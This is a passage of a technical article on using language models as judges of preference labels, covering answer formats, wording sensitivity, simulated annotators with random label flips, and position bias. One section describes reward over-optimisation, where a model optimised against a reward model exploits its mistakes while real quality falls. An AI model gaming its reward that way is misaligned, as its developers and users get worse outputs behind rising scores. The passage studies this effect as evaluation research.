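The other remedy was to request a JSON object, which is structured text that a program can read easily, containing a short explanation and a true-or-false field for whether the first response was better. The order of the two fields matters in principle. A language model writes from left to right, so the explanation can influence the verdict only if it comes first.

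How much the reasoning helps seems to depend on the model. Liu and colleagues tested 15 ways of running a judge, including debates between several roles and lists of questions for checking a response. Seven did significantly better than the short prompt across the 25 open models. PrePAIR, in which the judge analyses each response separately before comparing them, was the best on average, but it came seventh when the researchers ranked each method by its best result on any single model. Weaker models tended to gain more from elaborate methods, which may do little for a strong judge.

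Vaugrante and Hagendorff compared low and medium reasoning effort in models that already reason before answering. The judges checked answers to difficult exam questions against a reference answer, and the setting changed their accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points on average. Comparing two open-ended responses may require more thought than checking an answer against a reference.

Allowing ties lets the judge report that it found no difference, which a forced choice would hide. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), Yagubyan had two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compare 29 pairs of deliberately similar responses and also score each response on its own on a ten-point scale. The average scores within a pair differed by only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other. The judges could declare a tie but still picked a winner on most pairs. Their majority verdicts differed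 on seven pairs, and on three of those GPT-4.1-mini declared a tie while GPT-4o-mini chose a winner. A tie option therefore adds a new source of disagreement, because judges can differ on how large a difference has to be before it counts.

Ties are also awkward to compare with human labels that don't include any. Wei, He and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic Evaluation of LLM-as-a-Judge in LLM Alignment Tasks*, therefore deleted the tie option from every prompt they tested. This makes scoring simpler, but the prompts they tested differ slightly from the published ones.

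Even a simple answer format can fail. In JudgeSense, Claude Sonnet gave replies that the program could not read on 43% of the pairwise preference prompts it attempted. Dropping such replies can distort the results. If they occur mostly on close pairs, the remaining labels will make the judge look more decisive than it is.

### Reading a label from token probabilities

AlpacaEval's original GPT-4 prompt asked for a ranking of the two responses, which carries the same information as a single letter. AlpacaEval 2.0 gets more out of the same comparison by using the probabilities behind the answer. Its prompt calls the responses m and M and asks for the name of the better one. The program limits the reply to one token and reads how probable the model considered each name. The label is then:

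label for M = p(M) / (p(m) + p(M))

Suppose M is response B in the France pair, and the model gives M a probability of 0.60 and m a probability of 0.20. Other tokens share the remaining 0.20. The label is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.20) = 0.75, so the pair adds 0.75 to B's total instead of a full win. The label's log-odds are ln(0.60) − ln(0.20), or about 1.1, on the same scale as the Bradley–Terry scores.

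Averaging the judge's probabilities helps most on close pairs. If a judge gave the new model's response a probability of 0.6 on all 805 AlpacaFarm instructions, taking the more probable answer each time would produce a win rate of 100%. Sampling one answer per pair from the probabilities would produce about 60%, with a standard error of 1.7 points from the sampling alone. Averaging the probabilities would give exactly 60%, with one call per pair.

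The 0.6 is the model's probability of writing a particular token, not the share of people who would prefer the response, and a model can be far too confident. The division also hides how much probability the model gave to other tokens. If M has a probability of 0.02 and m has 0.01, the label is 0.67, although the model was almost certain to write something else, such as a refusal. For some of their tests, Janusko and colleagues pick the most probable digit from 1 to 5 even when all five are improbable, and they note that this method has the same weakness.

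Token probabilities are also harder to combine with written reasoning. Once the model has written that B is better because it rewords the question, the next token is almost certain to be B, so its probability reflects only that chain of reasoning. Recovering the model's uncertainty would require sampling several chains and averaging the results.

### How much the wording alone matters

A judge may change its answer on a pair when given the same prompt again, so two prompts can produce different labels even if the wording makes no difference. To measure the effect of wording, researchers have to compare the disagreement between two prompts with the disagreement between repeated runs of one prompt.

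Suppose a judge chooses B for the France pair with probability 0.9 under one wording and 0.7 under another. Two runs of the first wording agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and two runs of the second agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, for an average of 0.70. One run of each agrees with probability 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66. The two wordings therefore disagree 34% of the time, but only 4 points of that come from the wording. In general, with two possible answers and probabilities p₁ and p₂, the cost of rewording is:

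(p₁ − p₂)²

JudgeSense uses this comparison. Bellibatlu and colleagues took 880 items from datasets with human labels and gave each to 25 judges under two instructions with the same meaning. For example, one instruction asks "Is this statement factually correct?" and the other "Is the following statement accurate?", and both request a yes or no. The judges saw each wording twice, and all but one ran at temperature 0. These are the average losses in agreement, after subtracting the judges' disagreement with themselves:

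| Task | Items | Answer | Loss from rewording (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating a summary's coherence | 250 | 1 to 5 | 18.1 |
| Checking a statement | 250 | yes or no | 5.7 |
| Choosing the better chatbot response | 130 | A or B | 4.5 |
| Choosing the more relevant passage | 250 | A or B | 3.4 |

Coherence stands out mainly because of its five-point scale, which gives a judge more ways to change its answer. When the researchers merged the ratings into high (4 or 5) and low (1 to 3), the loss fell to 7.4 points.

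The relevant figure for preference labels is 4.5 points, but it is imprecise. The 95% interval is about 1.6 to 7.4 points after allowing for the similar weaknesses that models from the same company tend to have. Results also varied widely between judges, with Gemma 4 31B losing 0.4 points and Llama 4 Scout losing 13.1. The 130 pairs come from only 68 questions, the study includes no OpenAI models, and nobody independently checked that the paired instructions require the same judgement.

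The comparison can also make noisy judges appear less sensitive to wording than they are. In the France example, rewording moved the probability of B by 20 points but lowered agreement by only 4 points. A judge that never varied between runs would lose all agreement whenever rewording changed its answer. For this reason, Bellibatlu and colleagues don't interpret results for a judge that repeats its own answer less than 90% of the time.

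Yagubyan's test of wording gave a more alarming result. He ran two prompts 20 times each on ten questions with both judges, and the majority verdict changed between prompts in 5 of 20 cases. An exact 95% interval for that proportion runs from about 9% to 49%, and it is too narrow because the 20 cases come from the same ten questions.

Sampling probably explains only some of those changes. His main experiment ran each question 50 times at temperature 1, and on average 13.6% of runs disagreed with the majority. The majority of 20 runs matched the majority of all 50 about 97% of the time. If two separate sets of 20 runs each have a 3% chance of producing the wrong majority, they will differ about 6% of the time, or in roughly one case out of 20. This is a slight underestimate because the 20 runs were drawn from the same 50, but rerunning a prompt would still usually produce fewer than five changes.

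However, the second prompt added step-by-step instructions, so it changed the procedure as well as the wording. The responses were also unusually close in quality, which makes verdicts easier to change. JudgeSense therefore better shows how wording affects preference labels in general. Yagubyan's result is a reason to be careful with labels for pairs of similar quality.

Wei and colleagues had tried a different way of removing sampling noise in 2024. In effect, they took the formula that combines majority error and variance as independent errors and ran it backwards. If each run reverses the judge's underlying choice with probability q, the accuracy a of that underlying choice is:

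a = (observed accuracy − q) / (1 − 2q)

The correction overestimates a judge's underlying agreement because wrong choices flip more often than right ones. For AlpacaEval's best GPT-4 prompt, it would give an estimate of 77%, but the majority label reached 71.6%.

For GPT-4o at temperature 0, the correction is small because repeated answers matched about 97% of the time. Differences between published prompts were far larger. Wei and colleagues tested eight to ten of them with three OpenAI models and counted a pair as correct only if the judge chose the human-preferred response in both orders. Some combinations of prompt and model scored below 20%, and none reached 70%. Tossing a coin for each order would score 25%. The models account for some of this range, because GPT-3.5 Turbo did worse than the two newer models with every prompt.

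The newest models seem less sensitive to wording, at least on easier tasks. When Vaugrante and Hagendorff's judges marked 600 exam answers as right or wrong, switching between prompts of different lengths changed 2.5% of verdicts on average. Changing the reasoning effort, which leaves the wording the same, changed 2.0%, so much of the 2.5% may be ordinary variation between runs. Switching to another model changed 4.1%. On the 47 answers that divided the judges most, the figures were 17.5% for prompt length, 13.5% for reasoning effort and 36.5% for model.

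Longer prompts made the judges stricter. Accepting a wrong answer accounted for 81.3% of their errors with the shortest prompt and 52.4% with the longest. The difference is only roughly six answers out of 600, because the judges averaged 96.5% accuracy and made about 21 errors each. That accuracy figure is probably somewhat too high, because the researchers treated the judges' own verdict as correct whenever at least 90% of the designs agreed on it.

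A few label changes in one direction can matter more than many scattered ones. If rewording changes 4.5% of the labels on AlpacaEval's 650 pairs, about 29 labels change. If each change is equally likely to raise or lower agreement with people, the net effect is typically √29, or about 5 pairs, which is less than a percentage point of agreement. If all 29 changes favour the same model, its win rate rises by 4.5 points.

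The choice of prompt can also change which judge ranks highest. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's rating tasks, GLM-5.3 ranked first of ten models at judging toxicity under four designs and ninth under two others. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, however, the ranking of models stayed largely the same across prompts. The results are compatible because Liu's open models ranged from near chance to 84% accuracy, while Vaugrante and Hagendorff's ten newer models were so close together that small changes could reorder them.

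### Fitting a prompt to one group's labels

Developers usually fit a prompt to human labels by rewriting it and checking whether agreement improves on held-out pairs. Soft prompt tuning automates this process. A language model turns each token of its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. A soft prompt is a set of extra embeddings that the developer places before those of the text and adjusts by training. These embeddings need not correspond to any words, and the model does not change.

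Janusko and colleagues used 32 of these virtual tokens. Each embedding in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 numbers, so the soft prompt has about 131,000 adjustable values, compared with the model's 8 billion parameters. They trained a separate soft prompt for each model and each quality on 9,615 chatbot replies. Three people had rated every reply from 1 to 5, and the target y was the average of their ratings, rounded to a whole number. Training adjusts the virtual tokens to reduce the penalty −ln P(y), where P(y) is the model's probability of giving that rating. Reward models use the same form of penalty for preference labels.

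Adding the trained tokens to the concise rubric improved agreement with the human ratings in all 12 combinations of model and quality. The rubric with these tokens also beat the full annotation guideline. The tuned Qwen 3.5 9B agreed with people better than GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.6 Terra on all three qualities. The researchers used the test results to choose between two ways of initialising the tokens, which inflates the scores a little. For Qwen 9B the inflation must be small, because its results barely varied between training runs.

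This is good evidence that a small model can learn one group's way of rating, but weaker evidence that it has become a better judge of toxicity. On ToxiGen, a separate collection of toxic and harmless statements, the soft prompts improved every model, but Llama 8B's alpha was only 0.41, compared with about 0.75 on the shopping dialogues. Janusko and colleagues conclude that the virtual tokens mix knowledge of the task with the placement of scores and the annotators' habits, and that their experiments can't separate the three.

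The annotators' habits may include faults. If they reward polite phrasing and overlook a subtle insult, training on their labels pushes the judge to do the same. Averaging three ratings removes some individual quirks, but it keeps whatever the annotators share and weakens any minority view. A written prompt fitted to the same labels can pick up the same faults, but a reader can notice an instruction to prefer polite answers, which isn't possible with a soft prompt.

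Held-out labels from the same annotators won't reveal the problem, because they contain the same faults and a judge scores higher by copying them. To find it, researchers need labels from other people, such as specialists, or test items on which the suspected habit leads to the wrong answer.

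## When a simulator should be as inconsistent as people

A judge whose labels change from run to run makes a leaderboard hard to reproduce. AlpacaEval therefore recommends annotators with a variance below about 0.2 (fewer than one label in five differs from the annotator's usual choice). It makes an exception for annotators that simulate people, as in AlpacaFarm, because variance can be desirable there.

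### Thirteen annotators and a coin toss

Of the 13 simulated annotators in Stanford CRFM's pool, five used GPT-4, four used ChatGPT and four used Davinci003. Their prompts differed in the number of worked examples, the batch size and the answer format. One GPT-4 annotator was prompted to prefer long responses and another to prefer short ones. All 13 ran at temperature 1, so the same annotator could give a different answer on a second run. The choice of model caused most of the variation, and annotators that shared a model agreed more with each other than with the rest.

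For training labels, the team also reversed 25% of the pool's choices at random. The program replaced half of the labels with coin tosses, and half of those tosses gave the label that the pool would have given anyway.

| Annotator | Variance |
|---|---|
| Single GPT-4 prompt | 0.10 |
| Pool of 13 | 0.26 |
| Human annotators | 0.35 |
| Pool of 13 with 25% of labels flipped | 0.43 |

The single GPT-4 prompt ran at temperature 0, so its variance must come from elsewhere, such as the random order of the two responses.

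The pool's variance is 0.26 without flips and 0.43 with 25% of the labels flipped, compared with 0.35 for people, so flipping 25% adds more noise than is needed to make the pool as inconsistent as people. Both of the pool's figures match what we would expect if it chose its more popular response 80% of the time on every pair. In that case, flipping about 11% of the labels would match the human figure. If the pool is instead unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, it would take about 15%.

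### What flipping does to the labels

If the pool chooses response B in the France pair with probability p, the probability of the label "B" after flipping is

p′ = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × p = 0.25 + 0.5p

The same formula applies to agreement with people, which falls from 65% to 57.5%. It also halves the gap between any two models. If the pool prefers one model's responses 70% of the time and another's 60% of the time, the flipped labels give 60% and 55%. The random error stays about the same size, so detecting the smaller gap takes about four times as many labels. For a flip rate ε, the multiplier is roughly 1 / (1 − 2ε)², which rises steeply:

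| Flip rate | 65% agreement becomes | Labels needed | Largest possible log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17.5% | 59.8% | 2.4 times | 1.55 |
| 25% | 57.5% | 4 times | 1.10 |
| 35% | 54.5% | 11 times | 0.62 |

Random flips keep the more popular response ahead, since p′ is above 0.5 whenever p is, but they make the preference look weaker. However strongly the pool favours B, p′ cannot exceed 0.75, so the log-odds cannot exceed ln 3, or 1.10. A pair with log-odds of 2 ends up at 0.80 and a pair with log-odds of 4 at 1.05, so a clear win and an overwhelming one look much more alike. Stanford CRFM describes the noise as unbiased, and the pools with and without flips as representing the same preference function, but this is true only of the order of the responses, not the strength of the preference.

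The flipped labels also stop fitting the Bradley–Terry model. For example, if three responses have scores of 0, 2 and 4, the log-odds after flipping are 0.80 between neighbours and 1.05 between the best and the worst. No set of scores can produce this, because the gap between best and worst must equal the sum of the two smaller gaps. With equally many labels for each pair, the best fit places neighbours 0.63 apart. It predicts that the better neighbour wins 65% of the time, compared with 69% in the labels, and that the best response beats the worst 78% of the time, compared with 74% in the labels. The reward model therefore learns a compressed and slightly distorted scale.

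That compression may partly explain why one setting did not carry over from the simulator. The reinforcement learning method in AlpacaFarm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), subtracts a penalty from the reward when the language model moves away from its starting point. The team chose a penalty coefficient of 0.02 with human labels and 0.002 with simulated ones, and attributes the difference to the scale of the reward model's scores. But flipping labels only halves small differences in score, so it probably doesn't account for the whole tenfold difference.

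Even the order is safe only if mistakes are equally likely in both directions. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) uses a more general formula with two flip rates. If η is the probability that a clean label favours the first response, the observed probability is

q = (1 − ε₀)η + ε₁(1 − η)

Suppose 55% of careful readers prefer the shorter response, but hurried annotators reverse 30% of the labels for the shorter response and only 10% of those for the longer one. Then q, the share of labels favouring the shorter response, is 0.7 × 0.55 + 0.1 × 0.45, or 43%, so most labels favour the longer response. AlpacaFarm's random label flips cannot cause this kind of error, but a human preference for length could.

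### Over-optimisation

A reward model only approximates what people want, so a language model optimised against it for long enough begins to exploit its mistakes. The reward keeps rising while the responses get worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on the gold model's labels for pairs of responses, optimised language models against the smaller reward models, and checked the results with the gold one.

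For best-of-n sampling, the general form of best-of-16, the gold score followed the formula

R(d) = d(α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the optimised model's responses have moved from the original model's. For best-of-n, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or 1.8 for 16 samples and 5.9 for 1,024. The coefficient α reflects how fast optimisation helps at first, and β how fast the reward model's errors offset that gain. The score peaks at d = α / (2β). If α were 1 and β were 0.25, the peak would be at d = 2, or about 150 samples, and drawing more samples would make the chosen responses worse.

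Stanford CRFM looked for the same rise and fall in AlpacaFarm. The team trained separate reward models on labels from people, from the pool with flips, and from the single GPT-4 prompt. It then optimised language models against each reward model for progressively longer and measured their win rates with the annotators that had supplied the labels, except that the pool judged without flips. Win rates rose and then fell with human labels and with the pool, but never fell with the single GPT-4 prompt. With that prompt, best-of-1,024 also looked much better than PPO, whereas PPO did better with human labels. A researcher who relied on the single prompt would have optimised for too long and chosen the wrong method.

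In that last case, however, GPT-4 was judging models trained on its own labels. The lack of a decline shows that GPT-4 kept preferring their responses, but people might not have. The team showed people responses from only one PPO model trained on those labels, taken from early in training.

The team used best-of-n sampling to compare the pool and the single GPT-4 prompt, each with and without flips, to find out which kind of variation mattered. Without flips, win rates kept rising with n, even with all 13 annotators. The flips caused most of the over-optimisation, which was strongest when they were combined with the pool but also seemed to appear with the single prompt. By the calculation used for the pool, a single GPT-4 prompt with 25% flips has a variance of 0.36 to 0.38. On this measure, it would be closer to people than the full AlpacaFarm design is.

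The experiment is weaker evidence for AlpacaFarm's realism than it first appears. The team tried flip rates of 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35%, and picked 25% because it was the lowest that produced over-optimisation. Because they chose the rate to reproduce this effect, the effect doesn't count as a successful prediction. A simulator tuned only to match human variance would have used fewer flips and might have shown no decline.

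Over-optimisation can also occur without flipped labels. Gao and colleagues found it with labels that always favoured the response with the higher gold score, but they tested up to 60,000 samples. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues used AlpacaFarm's data, with a reward model trained on its human labels as the gold standard. With best-of-n, they had trouble seeing over-optimisation without noise, even at 12,500 samples, so they flipped 25% of the labels to make it visible. Noise therefore probably makes the decline start earlier, within the range that researchers can practically test.

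One reason may simply be that flipping wastes labels. AlpacaFarm's 10,000 noisy labels carry about as much information as 2,500 clean ones, and Gao and colleagues saw more over-optimisation with less data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, give a formula for this trade-off. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the achievable improvement grows roughly as

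√min(ln M, K)

Moving further than about ln M from the original model therefore brings no more improvement and risks over-optimisation. For best-of-n, the distance K is about ln n − 1, so the useful number of samples grows in proportion to the number of comparisons, M. If flipping is like throwing away three quarters of the labels, over-optimisation should begin at about a quarter as many samples. This is only a rough guide, because the theory uses Bradley–Terry noise rather than uniform noise.

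If bad labels cause the problem by introducing random errors into the reward model, combining several reward models should help. Coste and colleagues trained five on the same labels with different random seeds and used the lowest of the five scores. For best-of-n, ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30% without label noise and 75% with it. Collecting new labels during training also helps. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) relabelled the language model's latest responses and retrained the reward model over four rounds, which reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it.

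### Training a model that people will use

A noisy simulator may be good for comparing training methods and still be a poor source of training labels. Stanford CRFM tested this by having people compare several trained models with Davinci003:

| Training | Human win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO on human labels | 55% |
| PPO on labels from the single GPT-4 prompt | 50% |
| No preference training | 44% |
| PPO on labels from the noisy pool | 43% |

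The standard errors are about 1.7 points, so the noisy pool produced no detectable improvement over the starting model. The simulated evaluators, however, showed PPO in the simulator raising the win rate from 36.7% to 46.8%. A developer who relied on the simulated result would have released a model that people did not measurably prefer to the original.

The model trained on the single GPT-4 prompt's labels did 7 points better than the one trained on the pool's, a gap unlikely to be chance. Stanford CRFM calls this a trade-off between faithfulness and performance, because the simulator that behaved more like human annotators trained the worse model. But the pool included two weaker models as well as the label flips, so some of its labels may have been worse for reasons unrelated to noise. A third PPO run on the pool's labels without flips would have separated the two explanations.

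For deployment, there seems to be no reason to add noise on purpose. It costs information, and a developer can correct for it only in part. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a correction for direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains the language model on preference labels without a separate reward model. If L is the training loss for the recorded label and L′ the loss for the opposite label, the corrected loss is

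((1 − ε)L − εL′) / (1 − 2ε)

With 25% flips, this is 1.5L − 0.5L′. On average it equals the loss on clean labels, but the larger weights also increase the random error, so extra labels are still needed.

### Where people disagree

Uniform flips give every pair the same chance of a flipped label, but in the Bradley–Terry model annotators are nearly unanimous when one response is much better and split when the two are close. Suppose a simulated annotator chooses the better response 99% of the time on an easy pair and 55% on a close one. Flipping a quarter of the labels lowers these to 74.5% and 52.5%. Doubling the sampling temperature halves the log-odds of a one-token verdict, which gives 91% and 52.5%. Both methods have the same effect on the close pair, but flipping makes the annotator wrong about a quarter of the time on a pair that almost nobody would get wrong.

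Simulators in robotics and control research already model these two kinds of error separately. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) follows B-Pref, a 2021 design in which the label depends on the difference in reward, so mistakes are more common when the rewards are close. The program then flips each label with a small fixed probability to represent lapses of attention. It can also discard a pair or record a tie. In AlpacaFarm, sampling from the annotator pool at temperature 1 produces some of the first kind of error, and random label flips produce the second.

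Recent work mostly treats human label noise as uneven. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) describes more disagreement on complex or ambiguous prompts, and *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) makes the chance of a flip depend on the content and on how the two responses relate. These are more assumptions behind new training methods than measurements of where people disagree. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) provides more direct evidence. It compares models with human coders, leaving out one coder at a time, and finds that agreement drops sharply on texts that divide the other coders. Models also disagree most with each other on those texts. The result suggests that a pool of models will disagree on roughly the same items as people do, without added randomness, although the study tested text classification rather than comparisons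 between responses.

People sometimes disagree even when they don't find the two responses close. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two datasets in which several people had labelled each pair. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, some annotators strongly preferred one response and others strongly preferred the other. Averaging the labels can make such a pair look close even though no annotator found it close. Most disagreements came from taste or from vague prompts. Of the MultiPref cases they examined, 38% involved differences over length and 14% involved errors in the responses.

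The same data suggest that flipping 25% of labels spreads disagreement over too many pairs. Even if every pair has an obvious winner, four annotators who each have a quarter of their labels flipped would agree unanimously on at most 32% of pairs (0.75⁴ + 0.25⁴) and split on at least 68%. In MultiPref, which also has four annotators per pair, Zhang and colleagues counted diverging preferences on 39%. The two percentages aren't strictly comparable, because MultiPref's annotators could declare ties and the count leaves out pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference, but the gap is still large.

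Flipping labels at random also fails to reproduce the habits of individual annotators. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) finds that annotators differ in how often they use each label, a pattern that would persist if they labelled more items. AlpacaFarm's two prompts that favour long and short responses imitate such consistent preferences, while random flipping imitates a person who contradicts their own earlier choice. The distinction matters in training because collecting more labels averages out random errors but not differences in taste.

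A more varied pool could replace some of the flips, but language models tend to disagree less than people do. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), pairs of models gave conflicting safety labels on only 10% to 20% of items. Asking models to play different kinds of people might help, but *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of work on annotator disagreement, warns that the results depend heavily on the prompt and the model, and can exaggerate stereotypes.

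The pattern of noise can determine which training method looks best. The corrected DPO loss assumes that every label has the same known chance of being wrong, which is how AlpacaFarm adds its flips. It should therefore do better in AlpacaFarm than on human labels, where the errors are uneven and their rate is unknown. Later papers, including *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), have nevertheless adopted the 25% flip rate as a stand-in for real data. Researchers could compare methods under uniform flips and under noise concentrated on close pairs, with the same overall variance, to check whether a method's advantage depends on the noise pattern.

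## Position bias and how it is measured

Position bias is a judge's tendency to prefer a response because of where it appears in the prompt. This bias may explain why AlpacaFarm's single GPT-4 prompt gave varying labels even at temperature 0. In the France pair, a judge with a strong bias towards the first response might choose A when A comes first and B when the order is swapped.

Researchers noticed the problem early. Wang and colleagues documented it in 2023 in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, and Zheng and colleagues, who created MT-Bench, found it in further models and judged each pair in both orders to reduce it. In 2024, Shi and colleagues looked at what makes it worse. They concluded that the gap in quality between the two responses matters a great deal and the difference in length does not, according to a summary by Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More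 Pointwise or Pairwise?*

Recent estimates of position bias range from almost zero to more than 90% of pairs. They cover different models and tasks and use different measures, and the same judge can look unbiased on one measure and badly biased on another.

### Four measures

The simplest measure is the first-slot share, the percentage of verdicts, excluding ties, that go to the first response. If the program shuffles the responses or shows every pair in both orders, an unbiased judge should choose each slot about half the time.

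Swap inconsistency is the share of pairs on which the preferred response changes when the two trade places. To see how it relates to the first-slot share, suppose a judge sees every pair in both orders and never declares a tie. Let f be the share of pairs on which it picks the first slot both times, and g the share on which it picks the second slot both times. On all other pairs it sticks with one response, so each slot gets one verdict. Then:

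first-slot share = 1/2 + (f − g)/2

swap inconsistency = f + g

If f and g are both 15%, the first-slot share is one half, but the judge's verdict changes with the order on 30% of pairs. A developer who checked only the first-slot share would conclude that order makes no difference.

Researchers can also give the judge two copies of the same response to compare. Neither copy is better, so a consistent preference for one slot must come from position. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the first slot minus the share for the second.

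Finally, position can enter the Bradley–Terry model as a term κ (unrelated to Cohen's kappa) that is added to the log-odds of whichever response comes first. If B leads A by d:

log-odds of B when B comes first = d + κ

log-odds of B when B comes second = d − κ

κ is positive when the judge favours the first slot and negative when it favours the second. Half the difference between the two log-odds gives κ, and half their sum gives d. In BayesJudge, Zhang and colleagues prove that separating κ from d for a single pair requires both orders. With only one order, a good response in a neutral slot looks the same as a mediocre response in a favoured one.

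Like any bias of fixed size, κ matters most on close pairs. With κ at 1:

| B's lead (d) | B wins when first | B wins when second | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 27% | 46 points |
| 2 | 95% | 73% | 22 points |
| 4 | 99% | 95% | 4 points |

This fits what Shi and colleagues found about the quality gap. Order can change more of a judge's verdicts on close pairs even if the judge is no more biased on them. But κ is an average over many pairs, so opposite biases can cancel out, as they do in the first-slot share. For the judge that favours the first slot on 15% of pairs and the second on another 15%, κ would be near zero.

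### Telling position from chance

A judge can fail a swap test without having any position bias. Suppose it picks the same response in a pair 80% of the time, whatever the order. Two verdicts on that pair will differ with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 32%, whether or not the responses are swapped between runs. A swap inconsistency of 32% could therefore be entirely due to chance.

If order doesn't affect a judge's probabilities, the judge can still contradict itself by chance when the pair is swapped. This happens most often when all possible verdicts are equally likely, at a rate of 50% if the judge must choose A or B and 67% if it may also declare a tie. A rate clearly above these limits must be at least partly due to position.

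Researchers need a baseline from repeated runs in the same order. As with rewording, the rate at which verdicts change when the order is swapped exceeds that baseline by (p₁ − p₂)², where p₁ and p₂ are the judge's probabilities of choosing B when B comes first and when it comes second.

In the France pair, with d = 2 and κ = 1, the swap inconsistency is 29% and the same-order baseline is 24%. The 5-point excess understates the effect of order, which changes B's probability of winning by 22 points, the square root of the excess (√0.05 ≈ 0.22).

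### Swap tests on recent judges

In SAGE, a consistency test that needs no human labels, Feng and colleagues had three of the smaller models judge 1,120 sampled pairs in both orders. Llama3-8B-Instruct was inconsistent on 76.2% of pairs, Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 44.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on 25.3%. These rates include pairs where the judge declared a tie in one order and picked a winner in the other. Feng and colleagues call these rates "positional bias", although they acknowledge that their main measure of inconsistency also picks up the judge's randomness.

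Llama's rate is well above the 67% limit, so position must affect its verdicts. Chance could in principle explain the other two rates, but it probably doesn't explain Qwen's. When Feng and colleagues tested Qwen ten times, its average inconsistency had a standard deviation of only about 0.15 percentage points. If chance were the cause, different pairs would fail on each run, and at an inconsistency of 44% the average over 9,750 pairs (650 questions with 15 pairs each) should vary by about 0.4 points or more. Mostly the same pairs must therefore have failed each time, which suggests that Qwen was responding to the order.

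Judges in SAGE were also roughly three times as inconsistent when all the responses came from one model as when they came from models of varied strength. A constant bias toward one position would produce this pattern, but so would chance, since both have more effect when the responses are close in quality.

The responses compared in *LLMAdBench* are even more alike. Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) took 258 chatbot conversations and inserted an advertisement at four places in the same answer, adjusting its wording slightly to fit. Eight leading models compared every pair of placements in both orders, answering six questions about each pair, including which version read more naturally and which they preferred overall. Averaged over all questions, and over versions with and without a "sponsored" label on the advertisement, the judges were inconsistent on 31.4% of comparisons. Grok 4.1, the most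 stable judge, averaged 24.4%.

The question about overall preference is the closest to an ordinary preference label. These are the results with the advertisements labelled:

| Judge | First-slot share | κ | Swap inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.4% | −0.04 | 13.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 47.2% | −0.19 | 14.6% |
| Grok 4.1 | 47.3% | −0.19 | 18.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.6% | −0.59 | 24.1% |
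| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.2% | −0.87 | 28.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 54.1% | +0.24 | 31.9% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 38.6% | −0.58 | 33.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 35.7% | −0.80 | 39.6% |

Most of the judges favour the second slot, and Llama 4 Maverick is the only one that clearly favours the first. The human annotators as a group showed almost no preference, choosing the first slot in 51% of their verdicts.

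Gemini has the largest position term in the table, but Llama, whose term is less than a third of that size, gives inconsistent verdicts more often. The formulas for f and g imply that Gemini picked the second slot both times on about 27% of pairs and the first slot both times on about 1%, so nearly all of its inconsistency favours the second slot. For Llama, the estimates are 12% for the second slot and 20% for the first, which largely cancel in the first-slot share and in κ. These figures are approximate because the formulas ignore ties, but ties made up less than 4% of each judge's verdicts on this question.

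GPT-5.4 appears almost unbiased when measured by its first-slot share, and its confidence interval for κ includes zero. But its choice changed on 13% of pairs when the order was swapped, with the first slot chosen both times on about 6% of pairs and the second on about 7%. Without the "sponsored" label, its inconsistency rose to 23% while its first-slot share stayed at 49%. Chance could explain this, as could a preference for the first slot on some pairs and the second on others. Repeating the comparisons in the same order would distinguish between these explanations.

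Inconsistency also depends on what the judge is asked. On the same labelled pairs, GPT-5.4 was inconsistent on 52% of comparisons when asked which advertisement it would be more likely to click, possibly because a language model has little basis for an answer. A swap test on one question is a poor predictor of how the judge will behave on another.

Zhang and colleagues found even larger differences between models. They had three judges compare 1,000 pairs of news summaries in both orders, at temperature 0, and reply with a single letter for the better summary or a tie. BayesJudge adds and subtracts half of κ from the scores of the two responses, so the published position terms are doubled here to match the definition above:

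| Judge | First slot both times | Second slot both times | Other inconsistent pairs | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 38 | 68 | 36 | −0.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27 | 273 | 29 | −1.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 | 794 | 113 | −4.7 |

Claude Haiku was inconsistent on 908 of the 1,000 pairs, far more than chance could produce. A better summary in the first slot would need a lead of 4.7 to win half of Haiku's comparisons, and the same lead would win 99% of them without the bias. DeepSeek's position term is small enough that its true value could be zero.

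The larger values may be too low. When Zhang and colleagues tested their method on a simulated judge with a κ of 4, it estimated 2.8. They describe this as accurate recovery, but the method recovered the direction of the bias better than its size.

Claude Opus 4.6's κ of about −0.6 in LLMAdBench is far from Claude Haiku's −4.7, although both models come from Anthropic. The tasks and prompts also differed, so the comparison does not show that the larger model is less biased in general. But a developer cannot assume that a position term measured on a related model or another task will carry over.

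### Why identical responses can give a different answer

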